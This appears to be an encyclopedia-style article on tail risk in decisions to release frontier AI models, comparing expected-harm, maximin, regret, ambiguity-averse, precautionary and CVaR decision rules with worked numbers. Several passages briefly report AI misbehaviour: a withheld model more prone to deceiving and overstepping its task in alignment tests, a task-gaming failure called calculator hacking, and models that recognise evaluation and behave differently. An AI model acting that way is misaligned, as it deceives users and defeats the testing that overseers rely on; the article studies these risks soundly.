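# Tail risk in decisions to deploy AI models

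## The decision to release a model and what is unknown about it

Tail risk is the part of a total risk that comes from improbable outcomes with very large losses. It is named after the thin outer ends of a probability distribution, and insurers, banks and nuclear engineers used the idea long before it was applied to artificial intelligence. In AI, it comes up whenever a developer considers releasing a new model. The most capable general-purpose systems, called frontier models, answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Most of this does no harm, but occasionally a model deletes a database, deceives its user or explains how to make a poison, and some conceivable failures could kill a great many people. Before the release, someone has to judge whether the risk of such failures is acceptable, usually without knowing how rare they are.

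The developer nearly always decides whether to release a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an international review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, found no established mechanism for validating a developer's decision to accept a risk before release. Some regulatory frameworks, including the European Union's, require companies to give their reasons for going ahead, as Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*. Jackson (2026) argues in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that a private company should not decide whether the public gets a potentially dangerous product. Handing the decision to a regulator would change who is accountable for it, but the regulator would face the same options and the same unknowns. Policymakers also currently see little of how developers test their models.

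### The options

Many developers use a frontier safety framework when deciding whether to release a model. This is a published document that sets out how the company will evaluate, monitor and control its most advanced models. Most of these frameworks rest on if-then commitments, under which the developer adds stated protections or holds the model back if it reaches a stated level of ability. A pre-release evaluation tests what a model can do or how it behaves before outsiders get access. It may be a fixed set of questions or red-teaming, in which people or programs attack the model to find harmful behaviour. A safeguard is any measure that makes harm less likely or less severe, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests, filtering its output or vetting its users. Residual risk is the risk that remains after accounting for the safeguards.

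A full release lets anyone use the model, either through the developer's online service or by downloading the weights, the numbers that training produced. The difference matters for rare failures because a developer can add filters to its own service or shut it down, but it cannot recall copies of published weights.

A restricted release gives a model to only some users. In 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, only to selected organisations so that they could secure their own software. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) treats the choice of how to release a model as a game between defenders and attackers. Public release gives both sides the model, while early access for defenders leaves attackers one model generation behind. Across the successive models compared, early access was the best choice in 80 to 95 percent of simulation runs, and the share was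 highest for the step to Mythos. However, the inputs came from a panel of language models standing in for experts, so the percentages measure how well the result holds up when the panel disagrees and don't test whether the game is realistic.

The developer can also add safeguards before release. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, the company's Astra model was its first to meet the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, meaning it could, with the right tools, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. That rating required the company to strengthen its safeguards.

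A developer can also decide against release. Later the same month, OpenAI dropped a planned successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, as Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. According to Jackson, it was more likely than earlier models to deceive and to overstep its task in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports that by November the company listed it among models held back because they needed more time to meet safety standards. It can be hard to tell at the time whether a developer has cancelled a release or postponed it.

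Under risk management standards, the developer assesses the risk, adds safeguards and assesses again until the residual risk is acceptable or the developer gives up. The developer may also have to recall a model it has already released. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes separate stages, from research to internal deployment to external deployment, and the company requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. Ziosi and colleagues point out that outsiders know far less about how companies decide on internal use than about how they decide on public releases, although the most advanced models often go to employees first.

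### From a single use to a harm

Four quantities connect a release with the harm it does. For one kind of failure over one period, multiplying them gives the expected harm, an average over everything that might happen:

expected harm = number of uses × failure rate × probability that a failure leads to harm × severity

The failure rate is the probability that one use of the model produces a specified harmful behaviour. A failure does not always lead to harm. A person who obtains instructions for a weapon, for example, still needs the intent, materials and skill to follow them, so the chain has a separate link for the step from failure to harm. Severity is the amount of harm that follows if a failure leads to an accident or an attack, measured in deaths, money or another stated unit. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, counts a single incident as severe if it causes more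 than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses.

Even a tiny failure rate matters when a model is used often enough. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that answers a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output. On average, it will produce one harmful output a day. The chance of at least one is about 63 percent on any given day and more than 99.9 percent over a week. Evaluation sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions daily, according to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025). A test of 1,000 queries would have about a one-in-a-thousand chance of revealing the one-in-a-million failure.

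Invented numbers can illustrate the rest of the chain. If one in 10,000 of those daily failures led to an attack, and each attack killed 50 people, the model's 365 failures a year would lead to an attack about once every 27 years, for an expected harm of just under two deaths a year. If the volume rose to a billion queries a day and nothing else changed, the same model would contribute to about 36 attacks and 1,800 deaths a year.

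Release options reduce risk in different ways. A restricted release reduces the number of uses and, if the developer chooses its users well, the chance that a failure reaches someone who would exploit it. Training a model to refuse lowers the failure rate. Monitoring accounts or controlling the sale of laboratory reagents lowers the probability that a failure leads to harm, but doesn't change the failure rate. Withholding the model ends public use, though employees may still use it.

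The multiplication is a simplification, because a model's failure rate depends on who uses it. Angell and colleagues found that even innocent rewording of a query can change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. A determined attacker will try many rewordings. The users who provoke the most failures may also be the most likely to act on them, in which case multiplying the average failure rate by the average chance of harm understates the risk. The evidence is also stronger for some of the four links than for others. A developer can count its queries and try to measure how often a model fails, but what happens afterwards depends on criminals, hospitals and software patches that no test of the model includes.

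### Chance, unknown rates and unforeseen failures

Some of the uncertainty is chance. A language model samples each word of its answer from a probability distribution, so it can refuse a query once and answer the same query harmfully another time. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a small safety-trained model. Only 1.6 percent of the requests got a harmful answer when the model always chose the most likely next word, but 74 percent got at least one when it sampled 10,000 answers to each. This kind of chance is manageable, and could be insured against, if the failure rate is known. For example, if failures are independent and average one a day, about 37 percent of days will have none and about 8 percent will have three or more.

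A model's failure rate is usually unknown. Suppose one model fails once in 10,000 uses and another once in a million. In a test of 1,000 queries, the worse model will show no failures about nine times in ten, and the better one almost always. A developer who sees no failures can hardly tell which model it has, yet at a million queries a day the first would fail about 100 times daily and the second about once. Decision theorists use the term "ambiguity" for this uncertainty about the probabilities themselves. More testing reduces it if the tests resemble real use, but they often do not, because models increasingly recognise that they are being evaluated and may then behave differently, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

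Some failures have no test because nobody has thought of them. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, treat them as a version of an old problem in ecology: after observing a number of animals, how likely is it that the next one belongs to a new species? They applied their method to a public collection of sessions in which AI agents wrote software, with the failures sorted into 538 categories. On average, it took 3,045 sessions to establish, with 95 percent confidence, that the next session had less than a 10 percent chance of showing a new kind of failure. Broader categories would require fewer sessions. Most of these failures are presumably mundane, but a 10 percent chance of a new kind is still far higher than one in a million.

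GPT-5.1 introduced a new way of gaming tasks, which OpenAI named calculator hacking. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) shows that an automated audit of simulated conversations would have found it before release. Once the failure was known, the researchers could forecast its frequency in a later model, GPT-5.4. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the rate in real use was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

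### Frequent harms and catastrophes

That error was found because calculator hacking is common enough to count. Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations and 20 categories of misbehaviour, including sexual content and deceiving users about the use of tools, and could compare each forecast with what happened after release. For harms like these, a developer does not need to be right the first time, because it can track the rate, fix the model and do better with the next one.

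The same study put its detection limit for new misbehaviours at about 0.003 percent of conversations. A misbehaviour just below that rate could still occur about 30 times in a million conversations. Thirty rude or evasive answers are a nuisance that will show up in complaints, but 30 cases of real help with a biological weapon might be unacceptable. Jones and colleagues stress that with such high-stakes risks even one failure can be catastrophic. There are usually no past catastrophes of this kind from which to estimate a rate, and the first case observed may be the disaster itself. Ziosi and colleagues write that loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct or stop a system, is hard to measure because historical data are lacking. They add that analysts may have to rely on expert judgement for improbable and severe events in general, and that the limits of this method for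 frontier AI remain underexplored.

More testing does not remove the difficulty, because tests count failures without measuring how much harm each one does. If a failure becomes half as likely but twice as harmful, its expected harm stays the same and it is harder to find. After enough such changes, the failure is too rare to find with any practical number of tests, yet its expected harm is the same. Li and colleagues accept that this limits every method based on sampling, because if harm has no upper bound, no number of tests can bound the expected harm from unseen failures. A developer who wants such a bound has to set a maximum severity and justify it on grounds other than the test results.

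Evaluators therefore also search for the worst cases directly, and Williams and colleagues still consider such stress tests crucial for tail risks. A successful attack in the laboratory proves that a failure is possible but shows little about how often it will happen in use. An unsuccessful search does not prove that the risk is low.

The amount of evidence needed to release a model depends on the decision rule. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) considers a regulator who judges an unsafe release to be 100 times as bad as a needless delay and starts from even odds that the model is safe. If an unsafe model would do harm in one use out of 100, the regulator needs 915 tests without a failure before approving the release. If it would do harm in one use out of 10,000, the regulator needs 92,097 and, by the same proportion, a rate of one in a million would require about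 nine million. A regulator who refused every release with a conceivable catastrophic outcome would not need a failure rate, but would have to specify which outcomes are conceivable enough to count.

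## Expected harm and worst-case criteria

A developer that has estimated the risks of a release still needs a rule for choosing among its options. Suppose it has three. A full release would bring 100 units of benefit, with a 0.001 chance of a catastrophe that would cause a loss of 20,000. A restricted release would bring 60 units, with a 0.0001 chance of the same loss. Withholding the model would bring 0. The units could stand for lives or billions of dollars, and they cover everyone the release affects, including people who never use the model.

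### Four rules for one decision

Under expected-value maximisation, the most familiar rule, the developer multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability, adds up the results and chooses the option with the highest total. Full release has an expected harm of 20 units (0.001 × 20,000), which reduces its value from 100 to 80. Restricted release has an expected harm of 2 and a net value of 58, and withholding has a net value of 0. Under this rule, the developer should therefore release the model to everyone. Theorists usually apply the rule to utility, a measure of how much someone values an outcome, and call the total expected utility.

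Under maximin, the developer chooses the option whose worst outcome is best. A catastrophe would leave full release at −19,900 and restricted release at −19,940, while the worst outcome of withholding is 0, so the developer withholds. Maximin doesn't use probabilities, so restricted release oddly ranks last. A catastrophe is ten times less likely under restricted release than under full release, but the benefit that offsets part of the loss is 40 units smaller.

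Minimax regret comes from the statistician Leonard Savage, although Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, listed minimax rules among the "ill-founded" devices of the profession. Regret is the gap between what an option delivers and what the best option would have delivered in the same circumstances, and the rule is to choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Suppose that whenever a restricted release would cause the catastrophe, a full release would cause it too. If neither would cause it, withholding has a regret of 100 units, which is its maximum. If only the full release would, choosing it yields −19,900 when a restricted release would have yielded 60, a regret of 19,960. If both would, a restricted release has a regret of 19,940. Withholding has by far the smallest maximum regret, so the developer withholds again.

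Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, a working paper that became a journal article in 1989, analysed a rule for people who cannot settle on one set of probabilities. The decision maker considers every probability distribution that seems possible, works out each option's expected utility under each of them, and ranks the options by their lowest result:

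value of an option = the minimum, over all distributions P in the set C, of its expected utility under P

The rule is ordinary expected utility if the set contains a single distribution, and maximin if it contains every conceivable distribution. If the developer thinks the catastrophe probabilities could be up to ten times its estimates, the worst-case expected value is 100 − 0.01 × 20,000 = −100 for full release and 60 − 0.001 × 20,000 = 40 for restricted release. Withholding the model still has a value of 0, so the developer chooses restricted release.

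| Option | Expected value | Worst outcome | Largest regret | Worst expected value if probabilities may be ten times higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | 80 | −19,900 | 19,960 | −100 |
| Restricted release | 58 | −19,940 | 19,940 | 40 |
| Withholding | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

An error much smaller than tenfold can change which option is best. If the true probabilities are *m* times the estimates, full release is worth 100 − 20*m* and restricted release is worth 60 − 2*m*. Full release is best while *m* is below about 2.2, restricted release between 2.2 and 30, and withholding above 30. The developer only has to know which range *m* falls in, but forecasts of rare failures can be wrong by far more than a factor of two. The forecast for calculator hacking in GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of about 21. An error of that size would make full release worth −320 and restricted release worth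 18.

Restricted release is better than withholding under every probability distribution in the tenfold range. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* calls such a preference "objectively rational". The preference for restricted over full release is only "subjectively rational", because it depends on comparing the worst cases. Someone who wants a full release can dispute it by arguing for a narrower range.

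### The case for expected harm

Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, reports that most theorists favoured maximin or a variant of it for decisions under uncertainty from the mid-1940s to the mid-1950s. He writes that expected utility became the dominant rule after they noticed how often maximin led to unacceptable choices. Four premises support expected utility: the decision maker knows the probabilities, can measure all harms on one scale, will make many similar choices, and accepts the independence axiom. Not every defender relies on all four.

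The probabilities are the most obvious weak point in calculating the expected harm of a rare catastrophe. Gilboa and Schmeidler retell a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg in which one urn holds 50 black and 50 red balls, and another holds 100 black and red balls in unknown proportions. A correct bet on the colour of a drawn ball wins $100. Many people don't care which colour they bet on but prefer the urn whose contents they know. No single probability can explain this. To prefer the known urn when betting on black, a person would have to think black has less than an even chance in the unknown urn. The same goes for red, yet the two chances must add up to one.

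Defenders of expected utility can reply that these people are making a mistake and should act on their best estimate. Symmetry is a reason to choose one half for the urn, but there is no comparable basis for estimating the probability of a model's rarest failures. The reply still has force, because a good estimate takes the uncertainty into account. A developer that gives equal odds to its original probabilities and to ones ten times higher should average the two. Full release then has an expected value of −10 and restricted release has one of 49, so the developer restricts the release without adopting any worst-case rule. It would go wrong if it used the most optimistic of its plausible probabilities instead of the average.

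Expected value also requires putting every outcome on the same scale, from an hour saved for an office worker to a pandemic. The catastrophe's 20,000 units are somebody's judgement. If the right figure is 200,000, the expected values become −100, 40 and 0, as they do when the probabilities are ten times higher. A developer that measures its failure rate precisely can still choose wrongly if the severity is a guess. Some people would refuse to give the catastrophe any number, because no amount of convenience could make up for it. Their rule would be much like maximin, and they would have to withhold a model over a one-in-a-trillion risk of catastrophe.

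The choice also depends on whose losses the developer counts. A company worth 1,000 units cannot lose more than that. If it kept all the benefits and paid for harm only until it went bankrupt, its expected value from a full release would be 99. Even at ten times the catastrophe probability, it would be 90, against 59 for a restricted release, so the company would go ahead with a full release that has an expected value of −100 for society.

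Judging a choice by its average outcome is easiest to defend when the choice comes up many times. Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, compares a coin flip that pays $10 or nothing with a certain $4. People can reasonably disagree about which to take for one flip, but over a long series the flips pay close to $5 each, and almost everyone should prefer them. Everyday failures of a popular model resemble the long series, because over a million queries a day the total harm is close to its average. But repetition increases the risk of an irreversible catastrophe. If 100 releases each carry an independent 0.001 chance of one, the chance of at least one is about 9.5 percent, and there may be no later releases to make up the loss. Buchak also argues that people should evaluate sequences of choices as a whole, which counts against a developer that treats each release as one small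 gamble.

Another defence of expected utility applies even to a single choice and relies on the independence axiom. Under this axiom, someone who prefers option *f* to option *g* should also prefer a lottery between *f* and a third option *h* to a lottery between *g* and *h* at the same odds. Since *h* is equally likely in both lotteries, it should not affect the ranking. Anyone who accepts the axiom, along with some less controversial assumptions about consistent preferences, must rank options by expected utility.

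Many people's choices violate the independence axiom, as in the Allais paradox. *Lara Buchak's Risk and Rationality*, by Ahmed, describes the paradox using a random whole number from 1 to 100. With the usual prizes, most people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble that pays nothing on 1, $5 million on 2 to 11, and $1 million on 12 to 100. If both options instead pay nothing on 12 to 100, most people prefer the gamble. This switch violates the axiom because the only change was the same for both options. Ahmed notes that such violations may have no bearing on how people ought to choose.

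Buchak thinks it does and proposes risk-weighted expected utility, which lets a person give extra weight to worse outcomes. For an option with two possible outcomes:

value = worse outcome + *r*(*p*) × (better outcome − worse outcome)

Here *p* is the probability of the better outcome, and the function *r* expresses the person's attitude to risk. If *r*(*p*) = *p*, the result is ordinary expected utility. A cautious person might use *p*² instead. In one of Buchak's examples, a student has a 10 percent chance of a musical career worth 10 and a 99 percent chance of a legal career worth 1, with failure worth 0 in either case. Music has the higher expected utility, at 1 compared with 0.99 for law, but if the student squares the probabilities, music is worth 0.1 and law 0.98.

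Squaring makes less difference in the release example, because the catastrophe is so improbable. The value of full release falls from 80 to about 60 and that of restricted release from 58 to about 56, so someone can reject the independence axiom, give extra weight to the catastrophe and still favor full release. With *p*³, the values fall to about 40 and 54, and restricted release ranks higher. Both versions are much less cautious than maximin, as is conditional value at risk, which averages only the worst share of outcomes.

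### Fat tails and the dismal theorem

So far the catastrophe has had a fixed size, but a real one might kill 50 people or billions. Suppose that each tenfold increase in the loss makes it only ten times less likely. Full release then has a 0.001 chance of losing 20,000, a 0.0001 chance of losing 200,000 and so on, and each step adds another 20 units of expected harm. If the developer counts three sizes of loss, full release has an expected value of 40 and restricted release 54. If it counts five, the expected value of full release falls to zero. Expected harm grows without limit as larger losses are added, so the answer depends on the largest loss the developer counts. If each tenfold increase made the loss a hundred times less likely, all the larger losses would add only about 2 units, and the developer could ignore them.

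Statisticians call a distribution thin-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls exponentially or faster as the values grow, and fat-tailed if it falls more slowly, for example as a power of the value. It can be very hard to tell which type applies. Weitzman (2011), in *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, fitted one curve of each type to estimates of how much the Earth warms when carbon dioxide doubles. Both curves give a 50 percent probability of at least 3°C and a 15 percent probability of at least 4.5°C. For at least 10°C, the fat-tailed curve gives 1.4 percent, which is 20,000 times the thin-tailed curve's 0.00007 percent. Data from the middle of the range would do little to show which curve is right.

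Weitzman argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) that uncertainty about the probabilities themselves makes the tail fatter. In the model, future consumption grows at an uncertain rate. Even if the growth rate follows a thin-tailed normal distribution, people have to estimate its spread from a limited number of observations. Averaging over all the spreads that fit the data turns the normal distribution into a Student-*t* distribution, which has a fat tail. With each further proportional drop in consumption, the value of an extra unit grows exponentially, while the probability falls only as a power. The amount that people should give up today for one guaranteed unit in the future therefore becomes infinite. With more observations, the tail starts to dominate only at larger drops in consumption, but no finite number of observations prevents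 it from dominating eventually.

To avoid the infinity, Weitzman set a floor under consumption. The floor depends on how much people would pay to reduce the risk of a disaster that ends civilisation, by analogy with the value that economists place on preventing one death. The "dismal theorem" states that today's price for that guaranteed unit still grows without limit as the value placed on civilisation rises. In one of Weitzman's examples, this value is 1,000 times a person's consumption and the probability of the disaster is 0.005, so society should give up about 83 percent of its consumption to avoid the disaster. With a value of 100, Weitzman's rough figure for an individual life, the same formula gives 33 percent. The calculation gives no stable answer because nobody knows the right value for a civilisation.

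Nordhaus (2010) objected in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* that the theorem needs very special assumptions beyond a fat tail. If the probability density of very low consumption *c* behaves like *c*^*k*, where a smaller *k* means a fatter tail, and α measures risk aversion, then expected utility is finite whenever *k* + 2 is greater than α. For example, it is finite with *k* = 1.5 and α = 2.5, but not with *k* = 1 and α = 3.5. The theorem also requires zero consumption to be infinitely bad. A society that believed this would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of an impact were far below one in a googol. Nordhaus also examined historical collapses in consumption and found that their tails were too thin for the theorem to apply.

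Tests of the dismal theorem on climate models have given mixed results. *Testing the Dismal Theorem* (Anthoff and Tol, 2022) measured how fat the tail is in estimates of the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide. Two of three standard models gave no support to the theorem, while the third supported it at low discount rates, which give considerable weight to the distant future. A collection of previously published estimates gave the theorem qualified support.

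Weitzman had anticipated the objection to infinite expected losses. An analyst can always make the expected loss finite by capping the possible loss, but the answer then depends on the cap. That dependence is what matters for releasing a model. Expected harm is finite because a catastrophe cannot kill more people than exist, but a developer who considers losses of up to 20,000 deaths will choose differently from one who considers losses of up to 200 million.

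Nordhaus also objected that the theorem contains no policy choice. If no available policy can stop the largest asteroids, their enormous expected harm is the same whatever society does, so it doesn't affect which policy is best. For a developer, the relevant quantity is likewise marginal risk, the risk its model adds to that already posed by other available models. If a rival's model already creates most of the 0.001 chance of catastrophe, withholding the developer's own model removes only the remainder. However, several developers could each reason this way about the others, and together they would create a risk that none of them counts.

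Weitzman also asked whether the theorem would "freeze all progress" if people took it too literally, and proposed judging its relevance case by case. The paper lists "runaway computer systems" among about half a dozen potential catastrophes comparable to climate change. In 2009 Weitzman thought climate change was more critical than the others, but admitted that this might be "little more than raw intuition".

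### Arguments for precaution

Worst-case rules are most appealing when nobody can assign probabilities to the outcomes. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty, and *Knightian Uncertainty in the Regulatory Context* names AI as a field where regulators may face it. Gilboa and Schmeidler recall that in 1950 the statistician Abraham Wald considered it reasonable to minimise the maximum loss when the probabilities did not exist or were unknown to the experimenter.

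Gilboa and Schmeidler gave the idea a firmer basis by weakening the independence axiom. Someone facing the urn with unknown contents could toss a fair coin to decide whether to bet on black or red. This gives an even chance of winning whatever the mixture, so a person who is indifferent between the two bets might sensibly prefer the coin toss to either. The full independence axiom rules out this preference. Gilboa and Schmeidler require independence only when the third option *h* has the same value in every circumstance and so cannot serve as a hedge. They also assume uncertainty aversion, meaning that hedging never makes someone worse off. Anyone whose preferences satisfy these two conditions and a few standard axioms chooses as if ranking options by their lowest expected utility over some set of distributions.

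The theorem does not specify how wide the set of distributions should be. A developer that allows only for a doubling of its estimates releases the model fully, one that allows for a factor of ten restricts it, and one that allows for a factor of 40 withholds it. All three developers satisfy the axioms. Nehring (2016) cautions that a theorem of this kind redescribes a pattern of choices and cannot by itself explain it, so the set need not correspond to anything the decision maker believes.

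A worst-case argument can apply even when probabilities are known. Buchak (2023), in *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments*, distinguishes the pessimism of people who lack sharp probabilities from a deliberate choice to give worse scenarios more weight. Buchak's climate paper takes the latter approach and adds an ethical argument. A person may gamble with their own career, but someone deciding for others usually doesn't know how much risk those people would accept, and should therefore assume they are as cautious as a reasonable person can be. This argument fits AI releases well because many of the people who would suffer in a catastrophe never agreed to the risk. It doesn't go as far as maximin, because a cautious but reasonable person would accept a small enough risk for a large enough benefit.

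The best-known worst-case idea in law and policy is the precautionary principle. In the weak version that Buchak describes, a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for failing to take precautions. In the strong version, being unable to rule out serious harm is itself a reason to take them. *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (2017) notes that the principle can also be a requirement on procedure. A regulator could follow that version by requiring developers to present evidence before each release, without committing in advance to any of the three options.

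In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein defends a narrower principle that applies only to catastrophes. He gives three grounds for it. People sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of catastrophic losses. Politicians may delay precautions that impose burdens now and bring benefits much later. And some dangers have no known probabilities. Only the third ground conflicts with the expected-harm criterion. The other two are reasons to suspect that people who claim to weigh expected harm do it badly, and the same suspicion applies to a developer under commercial pressure to release a model.

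*The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change* (Steigleder, Keyserlingk and Richter, 2024) traces another limited version to the philosopher Stephen Gardiner, who took its conditions from John Rawls's defence of maximin. The decision maker must lack reliable probabilities, must care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and must face unacceptable outcomes under the other options. A model release can easily meet the conditions about probabilities and outcomes. The condition about gains is harder to meet and depends on what the model is for. People could manage without another program for writing advertisements, but someone with an untreatable disease might care a great deal about a model that speeds up medical research.

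### Harsanyi's objection and the problem of the cut-off

Harsanyi argued against maximin with the example of someone in New York who has two job offers, a dull and badly paid one nearby and an excellent one in Chicago. Taking the Chicago job means flying there, with a very small chance of dying in a crash. Maximin compares options only by their worst outcomes, and death is worse than a poor job, so a follower of maximin must take the New York job no matter how safe the flight is or how good the Chicago job is. The same reasoning would rule out ever crossing a street or driving over a bridge.

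Harsanyi argued that maximin's underlying fault is a lack of continuity. As the probability of a disaster shrinks towards zero, its influence on the decision should shrink too, but under maximin it never does. If better safeguards reduced the risk from a full release to one in a billion, its expected harm would be 0.00002 units, yet maximin would still require the developer to withhold the model and give up 100 units. Harsanyi accepted that maximin sometimes leads to reasonable decisions, but only where expected utility leads to the same decision or one nearly as good.

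Maximin's defenders can reject the comparison with air travel, because they recommend maximin only where statistics are missing, and crash statistics are excellent. This reply doesn't cover the street and bridge examples, since nobody looks up statistics before setting out. Maxmin expected utility improves on maximin because evidence can narrow the range of probabilities it considers, which restores continuity. If the developer can show that the probability of catastrophe is at most one in a billion, the worst expected value of a full release is almost exactly 100, and the developer releases the model.

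Supporters of precaution also reply that they mean only realistic catastrophes. Hopster collects several versions of this condition, including what the philosopher Henry Shue calls the "anti-paranoia requirement". The condition is sensible, but calling an outcome unrealistic amounts to judging it very improbable, so a rule that was supposed to work without probabilities now depends on a rough estimate of them. The choice then depends on the cut-off. A developer that applies maximin but ignores anything less likely than 1 in 20,000 must consider both possible catastrophes and withholds the model. If the cut-off is 1 in 2,000, only the full release has a catastrophe left to consider, and the developer chooses a restricted release. If it is 1 in 500, the developer ignores both catastrophes and releases the model to everyone.

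Weitzman objected to cut-offs because setting small and imprecise probabilities to zero discards the part of the distribution that may matter most. In principle, expected harm needs no cut-off, because very improbable losses add little to it unless they are correspondingly large. In practice, an analyst has to stop listing outcomes somewhere, and where they stop, like the choice of a cut-off, can decide the result.

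### The harm of not deploying

So far, the harm from withholding a model has been counted as 0. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) argues that strong precaution fails here because every course of action, including inaction, creates some risk to health or the environment. A rule against creating such risks is therefore "literally paralyzing", since it forbids both the activity and its regulation. A model that stays in the laboratory does not help doctors or repair insecure software, and people may die as a result.

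The release example can include this as a small chance that criminals with another model will launch an attack that causes a loss of 20,000 units, and that only defenders who have the new model can stop it. Either kind of release would give defenders the model. The worst outcomes are now −19,900 for full release, −19,940 for restricted release and −20,000 for withholding. A developer who follows maximin must switch from withholding the model to releasing it to everyone, because of one improbable scenario and a difference of 100 units. Under minimax regret, the largest regret from withholding rises to 20,100, and the developer chooses a restricted release by a margin of 20. Besides complaining that precaution gives no answer, critics can therefore object that whoever adds the last scenario to the list may be able to choose the answer.

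Rules that use probabilities are much less sensitive to such additions because they weight an added scenario by the evidence for it. If the attack has a probability of 0.0001, the expected value of withholding falls from 0 to −2. Even if all the probabilities could be ten times higher, it falls only to −20 at worst, and restricted release still has the highest value, at 40. Restricting precaution to catastrophes doesn't avoid the problem, because both taking a precaution and forgoing it can risk catastrophe. *Irreversible and Catastrophic* accepts that regulation can cause irreversible harm, and that eliminating the worst case can cause far more serious problems.

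A precaution against irreversible harm can still make sense without a worst-case rule, because keeping options open has a value that analysts can estimate. A developer can widen a restricted release later, but it cannot recall published weights. In the earlier example, the developer gives equal odds to its original estimates and to probabilities ten times higher. If it must decide now, its best choice is a restricted release, worth 49 units on average. If further testing could establish which estimate was right, it would choose a full release worth 80 in the good case and a restricted release worth 40 in the bad one, for an average of 60. The information is therefore worth 11 units. If a delay for testing loses more than 11 units through untreated illness or unpatched software, it does more expected harm than it prevents.

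## Conditional value at risk

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average loss in the worst share of outcomes, such as the worst 1 or 10 percent. Whoever uses it has to choose the share. CVaR lies between expected harm and maximin. It comes from finance, where investors use it to limit the risk of large losses on a portfolio.

### Value at risk and the average beyond it

CVaR builds on an older measure called value at risk. At the 99 percent level, value at risk is the smallest amount that the loss has at least a 99 percent chance of staying at or below. In the release example, a full release brings 100 units of benefit and a 0.1 percent chance of a catastrophe that costs 20,000. If benefits count as negative losses, the loss is −100 with 99.9 percent probability and 19,900 otherwise, so value at risk is −100. It is −60 for a restricted release and 0 for withholding the model. A developer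 that minimised value at risk would therefore release the model to everyone. It would do the same if the catastrophe were a thousand times larger, because a loss with a chance below 1 percent doesn't affect the measure.

CVaR takes these larger losses into account. For a full release, the worst 1 percent of outcomes consists of the catastrophe, which has a probability of 0.1 percent, and ordinary outcomes that make up the other 0.9 percent:

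average loss in the worst 1 percent = (0.001 × 19,900 + 0.009 × (−100)) / 0.01 = 1,900

The edge of the tail falls inside a large block of identical outcomes here, and only part of the block belongs to the tail. Averaging every loss above the value at risk would wrongly give 19,900. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, deal with distributions of this kind, which are common in practice because many models rest on a list of scenarios or a finite sample. Their best-known formula gives CVaR without any need to find the edge of the tail first:

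CVaR = the minimum, over all numbers η, of η + (1/*s*) × E[max(*L* − η, 0)]

*L* is the loss, *s* is the tail share (0.01 for the worst 1 percent), and η (eta) is a trial threshold. max(*L* − η, 0) is the amount by which the loss exceeds the threshold, or zero if it doesn't, and E is the average over all outcomes. For a full release and the worst 1 percent, the formula gives 1,990 at a threshold of 0 and 11,800 at a threshold of −200. It reaches its minimum of 1,900 when the threshold equals the value at risk, −100.

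The formula is useful because it lets a computer measure tail risk by ordinary minimisation while also searching for the best option. Liang and Yu (2026), in *Risk-Averse Inference-Time Diffusion Model Alignment with Finite-Sample Guarantees*, use the formula to steer an image generator away from its worst results without retraining it.

The table gives each option's average value over the worst share of outcomes. This is CVaR with the sign reversed, so higher is better, as in the earlier comparison of rules.

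| Worst share of outcomes | Full release | Restricted release | Withholding | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 percent (expected value) | 80 | 58 | 0 | Full release |
| 10 percent | −100 | 40 | 0 | Restricted release |
| 5 percent | −300 | 20 | 0 | Restricted release |
| 1 percent | −1,900 | −140 | 0 | Withholding |
| 0.1 percent | −19,900 | −1,940 | 0 | Withholding |

As the share shrinks, the choice moves from full release to restricted release at 45 percent, and then to withholding at about 3.3 percent. At 0.01 percent, the tail contains only the catastrophe under either kind of release, so CVaR gives the same values as maximin, including the odd result that restricted release ranks below full release.

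### Coherence

*Coherent Measures of Risk* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 1999) proposed four conditions that a sensible measure of risk should meet. If one option loses at least as much as another in every circumstance, it must count as at least as risky. Doubling every loss must double the risk, and adding a guaranteed loss of 10 must add 10 to the risk. The risk of two positions held together must not exceed the sum of their separate risks (subadditivity). CVaR meets all four, but value at risk fails subadditivity.

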